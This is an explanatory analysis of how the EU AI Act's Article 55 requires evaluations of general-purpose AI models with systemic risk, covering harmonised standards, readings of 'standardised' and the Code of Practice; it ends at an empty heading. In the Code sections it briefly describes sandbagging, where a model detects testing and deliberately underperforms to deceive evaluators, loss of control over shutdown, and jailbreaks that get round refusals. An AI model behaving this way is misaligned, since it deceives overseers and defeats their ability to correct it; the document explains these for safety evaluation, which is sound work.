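# Safety evaluations of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, and who defines the standards for them

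## Background: the AI Act, its rules for models and the role of standards

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its articles concern products that contain AI, such as software that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers the large models that many of these products run on. Article 55, in that chapter, requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them in accordance with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A protocol here means the written rules for an evaluation's tasks, model set-up, scoring and reporting. The Act does not contain such a protocol, and standards bodies, regulators, developers and outside evaluators all have some claim to write it.

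### AI systems and general-purpose models

A chatbot is an AI system, and the language model that produces its replies is an AI model. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act, the model becomes a system only when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface.

The Act's rules for AI systems depend on how they are used. It bans a few practices, including social scoring, and places heavy duties on high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. Chatbots and deep fakes carry disclosure duties, and most other systems carry no duties. This scheme suits single-purpose tools but fits large language models badly, because the same model can draft a letter, write software and rank job applicants, and its developer cannot know in advance how a customer will use it. The Commission's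 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models, but the Council and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many different products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping before release. Developers cannot directly measure whether a model meets this definition, so the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a rough test. A model generally counts as a GPAI model if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps, such as multiplying two decimal numbers) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission allows for exceptions both among models that meet this test and among those that do not.

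The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, for money or free of charge. The Commission considers a company that retrains somebody else's model to be its provider only if the change is significant, and its marker for this is retraining that uses a third of the original training compute. Providers of GPAI models must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds further duties, including evaluation, for models with systemic risk. An open-source licence can exempt a provider from some of the basic documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

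### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*, as amended). The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that contain it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples such as lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons, trouble in controlling autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. A fault in one hospital's scheduling software would not qualify, even if it seriously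 harmed patients there.

"High-impact capabilities" are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced GPAI models, so the threshold rises as more capable models are released.

Under Article 51 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*), a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. It may have high-impact capabilities, as established with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission may also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Measurement therefore matters for classification, before the duty to evaluate begins. To avoid disputes over each model, the Act presumes high-impact capabilities once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

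Providers may choose how to estimate that figure. A common rule of thumb, based on the model's architecture, counts six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data comes to 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

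Compute is only a stand-in for capability. The Commission concedes that some models behind the frontier may also pose systemic risks because of their reach or their scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). The Act therefore gives the Commission the power and the duty to adjust the compute threshold as technology changes.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can contest the classification with evidence that the model does not match the most advanced ones. Citing safeguards generally does not help, because the Commission considers that mitigations make a systemic risk acceptable but do not remove it. The extra duties apply as soon as the model crosses the threshold, and they end only if the Commission accepts the provider's case.

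The Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, regardless of their names. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. A version released in 2026 may therefore also have until August 2027 if it derives from the same run as one of those earlier models.

### What a model evaluation is

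A model evaluation is any test of a model's capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that is used to assess systemic risk. For example, the cheapest way to examine whether a model could help an amateur break into computer networks would be a benchmark of, say, 500 multiple-choice questions on software flaws, scored by the share of correct answers. Such a benchmark measures little besides the model's knowledge.

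An agent task more closely resembles a real attack. The evaluator gives the model a command line on an isolated machine and a goal, such as reading a protected file on a neighbouring server, and records whether the model succeeds within fixed limits on time and computing.

Red-teaming, or adversarial testing, tests a model's safeguards. Specialists might spend two weeks trying to get working attack code from a model trained to refuse such requests, then report which methods worked and how long each took.

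A human uplift study tests whether people do better with the model than without it. For example, the evaluator might randomly split 100 amateurs into two equal groups, give both groups internet access but only one the model, and set everyone the same exercise. If 20 of 50 succeed with the model and 10 of 50 without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The uplift would probably be higher if the comparison group had no internet access.

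All four methods appear in the EU's Code of Practice for GPAI models, along with several others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But naming a method leaves many of the test conditions open. Suppose a model solves the agent task in one attempt out of ten. An evaluator who allows a single attempt will most likely record a failure, while one who allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will record a pass with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, and neither has made a mistake. Better prompts, more tools, more computing time or further training can also change the result. Evaluators use the term elicitation for this work of drawing out a model's best performance. Unless providers share a protocol that fixes such choices, their published figures for the same danger may not be comparable.

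### How harmonised standards work

Under EU product law, the legislator usually sets the outcome a product must achieve, and technical experts write standards that describe how to achieve it. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, give the example of food safety, where experts can set an acceptable lead content in parts per million and non-experts can then apply it. They think such numerical limits are unlikely in the Act's standards for high-risk AI systems, because the field is too diverse and lacks decades of experience with stable products. Instead, the standards will probably describe processes that still need expert judgement.

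A harmonised standard begins with a formal request from the Commission to the European standards bodies. Experts in a technical committee draft the text, national standards bodies comment and vote on it, and the European body publishes it. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

That citation gives the standard a special legal effect, the presumption of conformity. Authorities and courts presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the part of the law it covers. A public authority that disagrees bears the burden of proof, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ on standardisation. Using the standard is voluntary, so a provider may instead interpret the legal text itself and defend its own method, but without the presumption.

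The Act applies this mechanism to GPAI models as well as high-risk systems, so the legislator evidently expected standards for models to exist one day. Under Article 40, a GPAI model that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the provider duties in the chapter on models, to the extent that the standard covers them (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*).

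### How a code of practice differs

A code of practice is a voluntary set of commitments that gives providers one way to meet their duties under the Act. Under Article 56, the Commission's AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting. It may invite providers and national authorities to take part, while civil society, industry, academics and other experts may support the process. Unlike a standard, a code does not go to a vote by national standards bodies. Independent experts wrote the GPAI Code, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the duties in Article 55.

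The Commission then assesses whether a code covers the required duties, and it must take the utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, in which the member states sit. Under Article 56, the Commission could have laid down common rules itself if no code had been finished by 2 August 2025 or if the finished code had proved inadequate.

The Commission judged the GPAI Code adequate, so signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. They do not get a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards provide, according to the Commission's standardisation FAQ. A provider that does not sign the Code must convince the Commission that its own method is adequate. A code has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard but is easier to revise. The Commission intends to consider formal updates at least every two years, and faster ones if there is a threat of large-scale irreversible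 harm.

### Institutions and dates

Five bodies recur in the dispute over evaluation methods.

- The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests standards, decides whether to cite them, assesses codes of practice and enforces the rules for GPAI models.
- The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers, and the Act treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission.
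- The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states and advises the Commission.
- The scientific panel is a group of independent experts that can alert the Commission to a model with systemic risk; Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, puts its size at 60, in a report by Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).
- CEN and CENELEC are two European standards bodies, independent of the EU institutions, whose joint committee JTC 21 drafts AI standards.

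The rules for models took effect in stages.

- 1 August 2024: the Act entered into force.
- 10 July 2025: the Commission published the Code of Practice.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of GPAI providers began to apply.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties, including by fines.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards for those systems were late. It did not change the dates for the rules on general-purpose models.

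### A duty without a standard

The AI Act refers providers of the most capable models to standardised protocols, but as of October 2026 no harmonised standard supplied them. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for GPAI models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026. Article 40 requires such requests "without undue delay", though for models only "as applicable", and MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has chosen to test the Code first. The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management for providers of high-risk systems, and compliance with it gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) sets out. The Commission first requested standards for high-risk systems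 in May 2023, CEN and CENELEC adopted this one in July 2026, and the Commission announced its citation on 19 October, nearly three and a half years after the request. If standards for models took as long, a request at the end of 2026 would lead to a citation in 2030.

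## What Article 55 requires

Article 55(1) requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The European Union rewrote part of Article 56, on codes of practice, when it amended the Act in July 2026, but it did not change the 2024 wording of Article 55 or of Annex XI, which lists the technical documentation a provider must keep. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

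The evaluation duty is in point (a), a clause of 34 words.

### The evaluation clause, phrase by phrase

Article 55 first requires the provider to "perform model evaluation". The Act does not define the term and sets no pass mark. A provider whose model is very good at breaking into computer networks has still met this part of the duty if it ran the tests properly. The phrase refers to the model, not the system, so a multiple-choice benchmark run on the model alone might fit the wording, although an agent task would reveal far more.

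The evaluation must be "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools". This wording is stricter than that of Article 56, under which the Commission need only take "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion and may depart from it. Tools are the software that runs and scores the tests, and they can change a result even when the written rules are identical. For example, two evaluators might set a model the same 50 tasks. If one uses a scoring program that accepts only complete solutions and counts 20 successes, while the other's program also accepts nearly complete ones and counts 26, the published scores would be 40 and 52 per cent for the same behaviour.

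Protocols and tools must also reflect "the state of the art", so a provider cannot rely on a well-known test that serious evaluators have abandoned. It is less clear how far a provider must go to use the most advanced practice available. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's references to the state of the art with proportionality and with the safety-regulation principle "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, a company keeps reducing a risk until further effort would be out of proportion to the gain. This would excuse a provider from a six-month human study if a cheaper test answered the same question, but a company with a frontier training budget could hardly use it to justify giving its model one attempt at a task instead of ten. However, point (a) does not include a word such as "reasonable" or "proportionate", and a strict regulator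 could cite this omission against that reading.

The clause continues with "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". This makes red-teaming compulsory, and "including" implies that red-teaming alone is not enough. The Act does not specify the number of testers, their skills or their hours. The duty to document matters because the AI Office cannot tell from a list of successful attacks alone whether the testers tried for two hours or two weeks.

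The closing words, "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", give the purpose of the evaluation. They are grammatically closest to adversarial testing, but it would be odd if the rest of the evaluation had a different purpose. Tests of customer satisfaction or exam performance therefore count only if they reveal something about a systemic risk. The provider has to decide which risks to look for. Recital 110, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* prints beside Article 51, gives major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors as examples and makes clear that its list is incomplete.

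*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it. This is a practical problem for evaluation, because a provider could fully follow an excellent shared protocol for testing cyberattack risk and still fail in its duty if the serious danger in its model was help with biological weapons.

### Risk assessment, timing and records

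Point (b) of Article 55(1) is broader than the evaluation clause. It requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether the risks stem from the model's development, release or use. It does not require standardised methods.

An evaluation is one input to this assessment. Suppose a model solves 14 of 40 network-intrusion tasks. Point (a) covers how the provider got that figure. Point (b) covers what follows from it, such as how many people could use the ability, whether the safeguards would stop them and how much damage they could do in the EU. A provider could breach point (b) by ignoring the result of a flawless evaluation, or breach point (a) by improvising its tests, even if the model is well protected.

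Neither point specifies when testing must happen. Under Recital 114, providers should perform the necessary evaluations in particular before they first place the model on the market, and should continue to assess and mitigate systemic risks afterwards. EY (2025) also reads the duty as covering tests both before deployment and on an ongoing basis. A recital guides the interpretation of an article and cannot create a duty by itself, but this one fits the text well, because a provider can hardly mitigate the risks of placing a model on the market if it only starts looking for them after release.

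Recital 114 also allows adversarial testing to be internal or independent and external, as appropriate. It recognises outside evaluators without making them compulsory, and does not specify when external testing is appropriate. Annex XI likewise refers to "internal and/or external adversarial testing" (European Union, 2024). On its own, the text of the Act therefore allows a provider to do all its testing in-house.

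Section 2 of Annex XI sets out what the provider must write down:

- The provider must describe its evaluation strategies and their results in detail, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations.
- Where applicable, it must describe its measures for adversarial testing and its adaptations of the model, including alignment and fine-tuning (further training that changes how a finished model behaves).
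- Where applicable, it must describe the system architecture.

These items are a minimum, but the information must be "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model" (quoted from the annex in the copy of the law published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm). That qualification should seldom justify brevity for models under Article 55, which by definition have the most serious risk profile.

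Providers give the documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request, under confidentiality rules that cover trade secrets. Article 55 does not require providers to publish it, so outside researchers may never learn which protocol a provider used.

The Commission has some power over these records. Article 53(5) lets it adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that detail "measurement and calculation methodologies" for Annex XI, so that documentation is comparable and verifiable. The article refers "in particular" to two items in the annex's first section, training compute and energy consumption. This wording does not exclude other items, so the Commission could perhaps also prescribe how providers measure and report evaluation results. But the two named items are physical quantities, and it would be a considerable stretch to extend this power to rules on how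 to test a model for help with weapons. Article 53(6) offers a plainer route, since it lets the Commission amend Annex XI itself as technology changes. Under either provision, the Commission would regulate how evaluations are documented, which would affect the evaluations themselves only indirectly.

### Three readings of "standardised"

In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most consequential provisions on general-purpose AI models "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". "Standardised" is a good example. If a provider's own staff write 40 network-intrusion tasks with fixed rules on attempts, tools and scoring, whether those rules are a standardised protocol depends on the meaning of "standardised". It could mean at least three things: that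 a standards body has adopted the protocol, that experts widely share it, or that the provider has fixed it in writing and follows it consistently.

If "standardised" means "laid down in a formal standard", the 40 tasks do not qualify. The Act's general design supports this reading. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 121*, standardisation should play "a key role" in giving providers technical solutions, "in line with the state of the art". The Act has so many provisions on standards that "standardised" could naturally have this meaning.

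The text of Article 55 counts heavily against this reading, however. Its second paragraph uses the term "harmonised standard", which the legislator could also have used in point (a) to limit it to such standards. The same paragraph lets providers rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published", which makes sense only if the duty binds them before then. If "standardised" meant formal standards alone, the evaluation clause would have been either impossible to comply with or without effect since August 2025.

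A less strict version of this reading accepts standards from any recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization. That would reduce the problem, but a provider would still have no lawful method for any risk that these bodies had not yet covered.

Under the shared-protocol reading, the test is whether qualified evaluators outside the company know the method and use it. Annex XI supports this reading because it refers to "available public evaluation protocols and tools", and Article 55 also uses the words "protocols" and "tools". The drafters apparently had in mind methods that already circulated among experts. The reading also suits the purpose of the duty, because if several providers follow the same rules, the AI Office can compare their results and outsiders can point out flaws in the method. The 40 tasks would fail this test at first, but might pass once other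 laboratories and institutes had adopted them.

It is hard to say how widely experts must share a protocol before it counts as standardised. Three laboratories might be enough for a rare kind of test but far too few for a common one. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because the tasks may end up in a model's training data and the model may then score well from memory. For biological weapons, a detailed public protocol might be dangerous. The newest method is almost never the most widely shared, so a provider that invented a better test would at first be using a non-standardised one.

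On the own-procedure reading, "standardised" would mean only that the provider fixes its procedure in advance, writes it down and applies it in the same way to each model, so the 40 tasks pass. Annex XI also offers some support for this reading. After public protocols and tools it adds "or otherwise of other evaluation methodologies", so the legislator expected some evaluations to use methods that are not public. Providers can apply this reading to any risk without waiting for a committee or a consensus.

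Counting a company's own procedures as "standardised" also makes the requirement much weaker. A provider could give its model a single attempt at each task, allow no tools, write this down as company procedure and follow it for years. Its results would be consistent but nearly useless, and nobody could compare them with a competitor's. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn more generally that giving providers wide discretion could weaken the Act's constraints on AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals with little human oversight. They have the same concern about industry's role in writing standards, so their argument does not simply favour formal standards over company procedures.

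The shared-protocol reading seems the best of the three as a general rule. It gives "standardised" a meaning of its own, it matches the language of Annex XI, and providers can comply with it now. It needs an exception for risks that no shared protocol yet covers. For those, a provider's own documented procedure has to be enough, preferably with a reason why the provider could not use or adapt an existing method. The main weakness of this reading is that Annex XI governs documentation, and a court might hesitate to use documentation requirements to interpret the main duty. The Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret EU law and could well read the clause differently.

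### A fixed method and a moving state of the art

Article 55 requires evaluations to use standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and these two requirements can conflict. A standardised method has to stay the same for some time so that results from different models and years can be compared, but the state of the art changes whenever somebody finds a better test or a better way of drawing out a model's abilities.

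Suppose a shared protocol contains 40 tasks. One model solves 12, its successor solves 30, and the next two models solve all 40. The last two look equally capable, although one may be far more dangerous, because the test has no harder tasks to distinguish them. If evaluators replace the tasks and the newest model solves 18 of the new 40, they can't tell how this compares with the earlier 30. They could run both versions of the test on one model to get at least a rough link between the two scales.

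Updating some parts of a protocol more often than others would remove part of the conflict. Rules on how to count attempts, report failures and record the set-up could stay fixed for years. The tasks and the elicitation, where progress is fastest, could change with each dated version. A provider with a better new method could also run it alongside the shared one for a while. Article 55 allows this arrangement but doesn't require it.

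Article 51 makes the Commission responsible for keeping the classification thresholds in line with the state of the art, but Article 55 gives nobody a comparable task for evaluation protocols. Providers have to notice for themselves when a protocol is outdated, and they have a commercial reason to overlook it, since the old test is cheaper and perhaps easier to pass.

The conflict would have greater legal consequences once a harmonised standard existed. A provider that followed an outdated standard would still have the presumption of conformity, to the extent that the standard covered the duty, even though its tests no longer reflected the state of the art. The provider would keep that presumption until the authorities rebutted it or withdrew the standard's legal effect.

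### The routes to compliance in Article 55(2)

Article 55(2) sets out three ways to demonstrate compliance with the four duties, but some important parts are loosely drafted.

A provider "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, which currently means the Code's Safety and Security chapter. After signing, the provider must also do what it has committed to.

The provider may rely on the Code "until a harmonised standard is published". Read literally, this means a standard that dealt only with cybersecurity would also end reliance on the Code for incident reporting and model evaluation. That would be absurd, and the sensible interpretation is that providers lose the option of relying on the Code only for duties the standard covers. "Published" could also mean either publication by the standards body or the later citation in the Official Journal, on which the presumption of conformity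 depends. For the quality-management standard EN 18286, the citation was announced about three months after adoption. If the gap were similar for a model standard, the earlier date would leave providers able to rely on neither the Code nor the presumption for weeks or months. The later date avoids this and seems preferable.

The second route, compliance with a harmonised standard, stays closed until there is one for models.

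The last route is "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". It applies to providers who do not adhere to an approved code "or" do not comply with a harmonised standard. Read literally, this would include every signatory of the Code, because no harmonised standard exists. Signing the Code would then be pointless as a route to compliance, so the sentence must mean providers who do neither.

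The word "approved" in Article 55(2) is now somewhat outdated. Until July 2026, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a formal decision that gives it general validity within the Union. The European Union removed that power in the Omnibus but left "approved" in Article 55(2). Recital 41 of the Omnibus explains that codes have "limited legal effect" and that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital also refers to Article 54(2), which concerns the authorised representatives of foreign providers, where it apparently means Article 55(2). Both seem to be drafting oversights, and the intention is clear enough that "approved" should now be read as "assessed as adequate".

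### A worked example

A provider trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold. It notifies the Commission and contests the classification, but the Commission rejects its arguments.

The provider gives the model ten attempts at each of its 40 network-intrusion tasks, and the model solves 14 of the tasks. Specialists then spend two weeks attacking the safeguards. Whichever route the provider takes, it must document the tests, their results and their limits as Annex XI requires, and it must also address the other systemic risks.

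A provider that has signed the Code shows the AI Office that its evaluation met the commitments in the Safety and Security chapter. It does not have to defend the Code's general approach, because the Commission has already accepted that. Any dispute is about how the provider carried out the evaluation. The AI Office might find, for example, that the provider cut the red-teaming short to meet a launch date.

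The second route is hypothetical. If the Commission had cited a standard for evaluating cyberattack capabilities by 2030, and the provider showed from its logs that it had followed each requirement, the AI Office would have to presume that the cyber evaluation complied. An official who thought the tasks had become too easy would have to prove it. The presumption would not extend to the provider's tests for biological weapons, which the standard would not cover, so the provider would need other evidence for those.

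Without the Code or a standard, the provider has to defend the method as well as its execution. It must explain why 40 tasks are enough to detect a serious cyber risk, why it allowed ten attempts and what the tests would probably miss. It also has to persuade the Commission that rules written by its own staff count as standardised. The choice between the three readings has the most practical effect here. The written rules and the logs provide most of the evidence the provider needs on the own-procedure reading, but on the shared-protocol reading it has to show that outside experts use similar methods, or that no shared method exists for this risk.

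The Commission, acting through the AI Office, decides whether a provider has complied, whichever route the provider takes. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the European Union restated this in the Omnibus. A national authority may receive the documentation, but it cannot rule that the evaluation was inadequate. Article 55(2) sets no deadline for the Commission to assess alternative means of compliance, and it does not require the provider to wait for the outcome before releasing the model.

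## What the Code of Practice asks of an evaluation

A provider that relies on the Code must carry out its general approach to evaluation properly, but does not have to defend that approach. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns the duties of Article 55 into ten commitments, each with more detailed measures. Samwald, Bengio and seven colleagues, all appointed by the Commission, wrote the chapter. Most of its rules on evaluation are in Appendix 3.

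*Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, includes a statement in which the chapter's drafters say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties under Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

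CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. That seems fair for the risk-management process as a whole, but for evaluation methods the chapter mostly lists qualities a test must have and lets the provider choose the test.

### Where evaluation fits in the assessment

The chapter describes two levels of evaluation. Throughout a model's life, the provider runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated benchmarks. The provider chooses the trigger points for these, which could be a date, an amount of training compute or a wider release. Lighter-touch evaluations do not have to follow Appendix 3.

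The provider must also complete a full risk assessment before it places the model on the market. It must repeat the assessment when something seriously undermines its earlier conclusions, and for regular updates on its most capable models. Appendix 3 applies to the evaluations in this full assessment.

The provider starts the full assessment by listing systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The list must include the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4, whatever else the provider finds.

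- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks cover attacks and accidents that the model helps to cause, for example because amateurs can obtain a weapon more easily.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

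Article 55 leaves the choice of risks to the provider, so this list is one of the Code's most concrete additions. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed a fifth risk, large-scale illegal discrimination. In the final text, non-discrimination is only one of the examples that providers draw on for their own lists, so a provider that finds no systemic risk of discrimination in its model does not have to test for it.

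For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how harm might occur and then analyses the risk. It gathers background information from sources such as incident databases and expert interviews, and it evaluates the model. In risk modelling, it works out the steps that lead from the model to the harm. In risk estimation, it judges how likely and severe the harm is, in figures or in words such as "moderate". Monitoring after release adds evidence. An evaluation can show whether the model can perform a particular step, but not how many people would attempt it or how much damage they would do.

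The provider then decides whether the risks are acceptable, and may proceed only if it judges that they are. It sets the criteria itself in a Safety and Security Framework, which it must confirm within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release. It reviews the framework at least every 12 months after release. For each of the four specified risks, the framework must contain measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. The provider also adds a safety margin for uncertainties, such as the possibility that its tests did not bring out everything the model can do.

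The chapter doesn't set common tiers. The second draft would have required providers to define their tiers, where possible, on a fixed scale comparable across signatories, but the final text has no such requirement. Two providers could therefore obtain the same result and reach opposite decisions without either breaching the Code.

### Measure 3.2 and the state of the art

Under Measure 3.2, the provider must conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" for each systemic risk, in every modality relevant to that risk, such as text, images or sound. The evaluations assess the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) and its effects.

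The measure gives examples of methods: question-and-answer sets, task-based evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies, model organisms, simulations and proxy evaluations for classified materials. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a dangerous trait so they can study it. A proxy evaluation replaces classified material, such as details of weapon design, with less sensitive questions that require similar skills.

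These methods are examples, so a provider can choose among them. It can skip an uplift study, which is slow and expensive, if it can show that another method is appropriate. It can't skip adversarial testing, because Article 55 requires it. Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed list of tasks. This is sensible, since testers who follow a fixed protocol will usually miss dangers that its writers didn't think of, but open-ended testing is also the hardest kind to standardise.

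The chapter's glossary doesn't define "standardised", which has at least three possible readings in Article 55. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as what providers of such models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A test that every major developer uses may therefore fall short of the state of the art.

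The definition helps against providers who rely on old, easy tests. It fits less well with reading "standardised" as "widely shared among experts", because a method at the forefront usually has few users. The Code seems to give the state of the art much more weight than standardisation, perhaps because there were so few standardised protocols to refer to when it was written.

The chapter does not assign anyone to decide which methods are at the forefront. A provider must be able to justify its choice of method to the AI Office on request, and the Office can accept or dispute that choice. One of the chapter's recitals also allows a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a simple benchmark may be enough for a model that fails even the easiest biology questions.

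### Scientific rigour

Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which consists of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

An evaluation has internal validity if its results are accurate for the test setting and its method is free of faults. The glossary suggests ways to show this, including large enough samples, measures of statistical significance, repeated runs under different conditions, close inspection of the model's outputs, and keeping the test questions out of the training data. It does not specify how large the samples must be.

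If 20 of 50 people in an uplift study succeed with the model and 10 of 50 succeed without it, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift runs from about 2 to 38 percentage points. With 25 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −5 to 45, so the study could not rule out that the model gave no help. The chapter sets no numerical requirement that would exclude the smaller study, which costs about half as much.

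External validity means that the results are a good guide to the model's behavior outside the test. A provider can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world and by testing in varied environments. A model that breaks into a practice network with no defenders might fail against a company whose security staff notice it within an hour. A test could also underestimate the model if the practice network lacks weaknesses that are common in real ones.

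Reproducibility means that the same inputs, code and conditions give consistent results, so that other people can check them. A provider might show this through independent replication, by giving the AI Office its test data and code, or by using "technical model evaluation standards". The Code treats a shared standard as only one optional form of evidence, although Article 55 seems to make such standards central.

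Appendix 3.1 requires all three qualities and does not rank them, although they can conflict. A fixed set of automated tasks is easy to reproduce but often unrealistic, while a month-long exercise with human experts is more realistic but very hard to repeat.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) asked readers how to put scientific rigour into practice and what the gold standard was. The final definitions partly answer this. They are ordinary criteria of good experimental science, and an evaluator still has to make many decisions to turn them into a protocol.

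### Elicitation and tests of safeguards

Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, requires the provider to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that testers fail to bring out the model's abilities and the risk that the model deceives them. For instance, a model might detect that it is being tested and deliberately perform badly, which evaluators call sandbagging. The appendix suggests the usual techniques, such as better prompts and additional training.

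The Code also sets two minimum requirements for elicitation. It must match what people misusing the model in the provider's risk scenario could achieve, and it must match how customers are likely to use the model, including their tools. A provider that gave its model only one attempt at each hacking task would probably fail the first requirement, because real attackers can try again.

How much elicitation is enough therefore depends on the attacker in the scenario, and the provider writes the scenario. A lone amateur justifies far less work than a criminal organisation. The chapter is more precise about attackers when it covers protection against model theft. Its glossary describes non-state attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on an operation. A provider could use this profile in its cyber evaluation,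 but Appendix 3.2 does not require it to.

Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to test its safeguards under attack, for example with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) or by retraining the model to remove its restraints. The depth of testing depends on how far the acceptance decision relies on the safeguard. For example, a filter needs severe testing if it is all that stops users from asking a model to plan a serious cyberattack that the model is able to plan, but a weaker test is enough if the model could not plan the attack anyway. The provider must also consider how likely the safeguard's effectiveness is to change. The appendix does not specify how many testers or hours are needed, or what share of attacks may succeed.

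### Teams, time and access

Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Appendix 3.4 gives three examples of suitable qualifications: a relevant PhD or equivalent research or engineering experience; having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years of relevant work.

The teams also need suitable access to the model, which can include its internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards, often called the helpful-only version. Without that version, testers may mistake a refusal to do a task for an inability to do it. The provider must also supply adequate computing power, staff and engineering support, partly to find software bugs that make the model look weaker than it is.

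The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", including the time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. Because this is an example, a provider could defend a shorter period for a simple, established test. The figure is the closest the chapter comes to a number for how to conduct an evaluation, and it measures only effort, not the quality of the test.

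### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

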